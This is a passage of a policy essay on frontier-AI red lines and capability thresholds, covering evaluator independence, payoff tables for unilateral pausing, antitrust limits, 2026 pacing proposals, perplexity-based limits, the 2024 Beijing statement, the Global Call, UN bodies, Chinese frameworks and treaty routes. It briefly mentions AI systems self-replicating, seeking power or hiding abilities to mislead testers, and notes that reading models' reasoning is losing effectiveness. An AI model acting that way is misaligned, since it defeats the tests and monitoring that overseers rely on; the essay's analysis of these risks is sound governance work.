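The wider pool of experts is small too. Ziosi and co-authors conclude in Carnegie's report on California's law that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports. Such moves spread expertise, but experts who may later want a job at a company have a reason to judge it leniently.

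Payment creates a similar pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to get the next contract. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to keep granting access.

Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews are stricter about ownership than about income. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company. But the policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is one that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so one that got 90 percent of its income from them might still qualify. A regulator could reduce the pressure on evaluators by choosing them itself and collecting the fee from the developer. The developer could then no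 longer replace an evaluator it found too critical.

### Signs of a quietly missed threshold

The clearest proof that a developer broke its commitment would be a dated record of a test result above the cut-off, with no determination and no new safeguards by the deadline. Only staff, embedded evaluators and regulators who can demand documents are likely to see such a record. Everyone else has to look for indirect signs, such as an overdue model report, a switch to an easier test, or a threshold dropped from a policy.

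xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. SaferAI found that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. xAI did not break a policy in force, because the thresholds were only in a draft, but it never publicly explained whether it removed them because they were wrong or because they were inconvenient.

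An outsider with access to the model can check more directly by repeating the test. In the illustrative rule on network intrusion, a model is below the threshold if it takes over the network in at most 4 of 181 runs. Suppose the developer reports 4 takeovers in 181 runs, and an outside tester using the same settings gets 6 in 60. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, results at least this lopsided would occur about 1.7 percent of the time. The developer may have hidden successful runs, tested an earlier version of the model, or made an honest mistake. Investigators could use the logs to find out which explanation is right, but the developer should treat the model as over the threshold in the meantime.

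## Agreeing on one line across companies and countries

Even if outside testers hold one developer to its threshold, a rival with a looser threshold may release an equally dangerous model. The careful developer then loses customers and prevents little harm. Competitor clauses are one response. Another is for all the leading developers, and the countries they work in, to accept the same red line.

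### The cost of stopping alone

Suppose two companies have each trained a model that crosses a red line, and each can release it or hold it back. In this illustration, if both make the same choice, they split a market worth $10 billion. If only one releases its model, it takes $9 billion and the other keeps $1 billion. Once either model is public, misuse costs each company $3 billion in lawsuits, attacks and lost trust, and releasing the second model adds no further harm.

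| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A releases | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 2 instead of −2 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. The table leaves out everyone else harmed by the misuse, so the public's loss is larger than the companies'.

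Now suppose both accept a shared line, and a company that breaks it faces a fine of 4 and an even chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is 2. Releasing alone now earns 4, which is less than the 5 from holding back. But if the rival releases anyway, a company still does better by joining it (0) than by holding back (−2), so each company wants to do whatever the other does. If q is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when

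> 5q − 2(1 − q) > 4q

which works out to q above two-thirds. Verification therefore does more than catch cheats. It also gives a company that would like to comply enough confidence that its rival is complying too. Without that confidence, the expected penalty would have to exceed 4 before holding back became the better choice regardless of the rival.

Existing fines look small compared with these figures. California's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be 0.001 in the table. The EU's 3 percent of turnover would be 0.6 for a company with $20 billion in revenue, still less than the 1 a company gains by releasing alone. An order to withdraw the model would deter companies more, because it would also take away the extra customers.

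Real companies have more room to slow down alone than they would in a one-time contest, because they compete for years and because recruits and regulators notice how they behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals. But OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries face intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

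### Common tests and standards

Companies can't verify a shared red line until they measure the same thing in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose. It publishes guidance on thresholds and testing, but it can't make a member adopt a particular threshold.

The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, is a newer attempt. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can use to check a model or piece of infrastructure. An assessor in one country could then rely on another assessor's evidence. OpenAI, which helped found Appia, also wants evaluators to disclose which tools and resources they allowed the model, how they elicited its abilities and how they checked the results.

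A standard test method would make different companies' scores easier to compare, but it wouldn't supply a pass mark, so two companies could run the same intrusion test and still set their red lines at different scores. Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold that would provide that mark, but no company has adopted it.

Assessors will later judge the companies that founded such bodies. These companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in criteria that their current models already meet. Governments can reduce this problem by using the bodies' methods but setting the pass marks themselves.

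### What competition law allows

An agreement between rivals to hold back a product is also legally risky. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly delay a model limit what their customers can buy. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

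The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing a test method or a warning about a security flaw has little effect on competition, but exchanging launch dates or promising each other to stop at the same point affects it directly. A company that publishes its own threshold and follows it alone has made no agreement, though this brings back the problem in the payoff table.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing in 2023. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies other developers, who pause related work until safety precautions are in place. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, by signing an agreement, by hiring the same auditor, or because a law requires it. The signed agreement would probably be the hardest to defend under competition law. The legal requirement would be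 the easiest, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

Several remedies are available in the United States without a new safety law:

- Companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to object. A favourable answer gives some comfort but does not stop customers or competitors from suing.
- Companies can work through a standards organisation. A federal law from 2004 requires courts to weigh the benefits of an organisation's standard-setting and can spare it triple damages, but the protection does not extend to its members.
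- Companies can jointly lobby for a rule that binds them all, which the courts generally protect as petitioning the government.

Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety pauses. It would need to apply only when an outside party determines that a published trigger has been met, or companies could use "safety" as an excuse to protect their prices. Lobbying for a binding rule seems the best of these options because it solves both the legal problem and the payoff problem, but the companies may ask for a rule that suits them and hurts smaller rivals.

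### The calls to slow down together

By autumn 2026, the heads of several rival companies had said publicly that they should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

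At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even with such audits, each company would still have its own rules.

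Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the payoff table, if there were monitoring but no penalties, both companies would still be better off releasing. Karpf is right that monitoring needs penalties behind it, but monitoring has to come first because a government can't penalise a violation nobody has detected.

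### A shared trigger

Companies and countries can agree to slow down more easily than they can agree on when to do it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared safety bars exist. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes this to include international coordination to enforce formal safety bars.

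In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

> perplexity = exp(total surprise ÷ number of tokens)

The surprise at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

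Every developer can calculate a score like this, it changes smoothly as models improve, and testers can use unpublished text that no model has seen. Unlike a set of hacking puzzles, it doesn't saturate, at least until models predict text about as well as anybody could.

Companies would have to agree on how to calculate perplexity, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is exp(500/250), or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 200, its perplexity is exp(500/200), or about 12.2. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

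Cheating would also be easy. A developer could worsen its score enough to stay below the line by submitting an older model or adding noise to the predictions. Inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the model the company was using.

Perplexity is also only loosely related to any particular harm. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at breaking into networks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests and has published how its own scores changed over time. Used this way, perplexity resembles a compute threshold. It could be used to choose which models need close examination, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which ones are safe.

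### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On 29 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and people's abilities improved. Developers would have to show at each threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. If several companies applied the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do.

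OpenAI wants the first check to focus on whether people can monitor what a system does, which is a good place to start. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and Pachocki acknowledges that this method is becoming less effective. A threshold tied to monitoring could therefore affect models that companies are already building, while one tied to a distant ability would require nothing of them for years.

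However, the company did not specify the level of the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that it also did not say who would verify that a developer can spot risky behaviour. A rival can endorse such a proposal without giving anything up. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that chief executive Sam Altman walked employees through three proposals discussed in the industry. The article predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree. Proposing even a provisional number would at least show what the developers disagree about.

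### How much time a delay buys

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation and describes some steps that Anthropic was already taking. The outline covers risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on automated AI research and a way to pace the most advanced models. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined process that limits arbitrary decisions.

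Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead.

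The public gains much less time than the company gives up. Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods.

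The estimate doesn't measure everything the delay might achieve. Amodei's main aims were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable. But one company's pretraining delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time.

A waiting period would do more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea with the same forecasting model that Lifland's group uses.

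| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
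| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The waits add up because Lifland assumes a developer applies one to every improved model. Gould and Bostock explain that the total is still modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Since all the estimates come from one forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

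Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computation that companies use for AI research. An advantage of a cap is that officials can measure computation without first deciding whether a model is safe.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so the slowdown would have to be international. Amodei supports coordination with China but considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, an American law could enforce a line on every American company without making the risk very small.

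### The 2024 Beijing statement

Chinese and Western scientists had already shown that they could agree on where some of the lines should be. In March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met in Beijing and signed a statement with five red lines. They wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
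- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The last of these protects the tests for the others, because a model that hides its abilities can pass any of those tests. The signatories also called on countries to register models and training runs above certain levels of computation or capability.

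The wording needs much more work before anyone could enforce it. "Serious financial losses" might mean $1 million or $1 billion. The line on self-improvement depends on human approval, which a company could give once for an entire automated research programme. The scientists also signed as individuals, so neither government had agreed to anything. Still, the statement suggests that the two countries could agree on which dangers to address.

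### The Global Call and its missing line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to governments in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and more than 90 organisations have signed it. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The Call asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

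One criticism of the Call is that it doesn't name a precise line, so a government could support it in full and still reject any particular limit. The organisers reply that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing specific red lines, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. They do list examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that people can't shut down.

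The reply makes sense as campaign strategy. Experts who disagree about the right cyber threshold can still ask governments to start negotiating, and a detailed text might have lost many signatures. But the organisers' examples leave much to be settled later. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Astra may have some of the relevant abilities, but the company could say it controlled the release by limiting access to the advanced cyber functions. The example doesn't specify how much control is enough, so a regulator would have to decide.

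The organisers report that six risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, came up in all their workshops. They see this as possible agreement on what is unacceptable. This overlap is a useful start, but companies' frameworks have covered many of the same risks for years and still set different thresholds.

The timetable was also inconsistent. The Call demands an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' plan aimed only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, by that date. Even the plan's intermediate steps were ambitious. The organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Their later account of progress mentions a meeting held during that summit and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no such endorsement.

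### What the United Nations has produced

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies that could contribute to a red line. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives them a place to discuss it, and its first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The campaign wanted the panel to publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, and the Dialogue to list such lines in its outcome document.

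Neither body can impose a limit. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the evidence on a threshold but can't tell states to adopt that threshold. Its mandate also excludes military uses, so it can't cover some of the Call's examples. The Dialogue is a forum, so any binding rule would need separate negotiations.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Call's deadline, no binding international agreement on AI red lines was in force. The UN had created institutions that might help write one. Existing agreements cover only parts of the problem. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, but it has no penalties. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and sets no capability thresholds.

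American policy has been one obstacle. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. That position still allows narrower cooperation. Amodei notes with approval that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Yellow and red lines in China

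Chinese researchers have developed their own version of capability thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework with two lines for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable. Together they divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Response |
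|---|---|
| Green, below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continued monitoring |
| Yellow, between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red, past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The yellow line comes earlier than most Western companies' capability thresholds but does more than an alert threshold, because crossing it leads to safeguards as well as closer testing. This reduces the pressure on the red line, since a developer that has already restricted its model has less to lose from admitting that the danger is growing.

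When the laboratory applied the framework to leading Chinese and Western models in 2025, it found none in the red zone. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. These results predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so they are out of date, but they show that a Chinese institution had the same difficulty with biology as Anthropic.

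A research institute's framework does not bind Chinese companies. Z.ai signed both the Seoul commitments and the Call, but METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks included none from Z.ai. Chinese developers also often publish model weights, and nobody can recall a model after other people have downloaded it, so a shared line would have to apply before publication.

Some Chinese commentators reject slowing down altogether. Huxiu's opinion article *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's 'AI brakes' argument", 2026) argues that slowing down means a country that is behind can never catch up. On this view, international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards legally protect the leaders' position.

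This objection is strong against a rule that slows every country equally, since the gap between them would remain. It is weaker against a capability threshold, which the leader reaches first. American companies would have to stop or add safeguards while Chinese companies were still free to advance to the same point. But Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it negotiates, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a limit from a country that is also trying to hold it back.

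### Four routes to an agreement

Governments could pursue a common line in four main ways. The table compares them, partly by looking at older treaties.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution | Months for a resolution, probably years for a treaty | Potentially every country | None from a resolution alone; a treaty could create an inspectorate |
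| G7 statement | Months, if leaders agree | Seven rich democracies, without China | Mostly voluntary company reports and national institutes |
| US–China deal | Fast if both leaders want it, otherwise blocked | The two countries with most of the leading developers | Inspections or monitoring that the two would have to design |
| Coalition of willing states | Perhaps one to two years | Only the members, unless they restrict access to their markets | Whatever members allow on their own territory |

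A General Assembly resolution would take little effort and give smaller countries a say, but it would not bind anybody. A treaty could, but it would take longer. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before it opened for signature in 1993. Its inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it.

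The G7 could act sooner. France holds the group's presidency until the end of 2026 and named AI safety a priority in February. A red line agreed by the G7 would cover the leading American companies and Google DeepMind's work in Britain. But it would leave out China, so it would do little to answer Lifland's objection.

Coalitions can move quickly because they don't wait for the most reluctant country. Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty launched negotiations in October 1996 and signed the text about fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still protects people in the countries that accept it, but a ban on dangerous AI models would protect nobody if the countries that build them stayed outside. A coalition that included the EU would have some influence because it could keep models that had not passed the agreed test out of its market, but it could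 not easily stop a company from using them internally.

A deal between the United States and China would cover the most dangerous models with the fewest signatories. As a precedent, the two governments agreed in 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement was easy to accept because neither side wanted to let AI make that decision. A capability threshold would restrict something both want, so it would need much stronger verification. A sensible first deal would cover a single danger that threatens both, such as AI help with biological weapons, and begin with shared tests and incident reports. Other countries could join later through the UN.

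Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of advanced AI. Neither country in an agreement will hand over its best model to prove that it is harmless, but inspections might make that unnecessary. For a cyber threshold, inspectors could bring an unpublished intrusion test to the developer's data centre, watch it run and take away only the number of successful attempts, which would reveal very little about how the model works.

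Establishing that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere is harder, because a test covers only the model the developer presents. Inspectors would also need to account for large stocks of chips and the electricity data centres use. An agreement on what models may do would therefore probably have to include some limits on computation, or at least a shared record of where it is.
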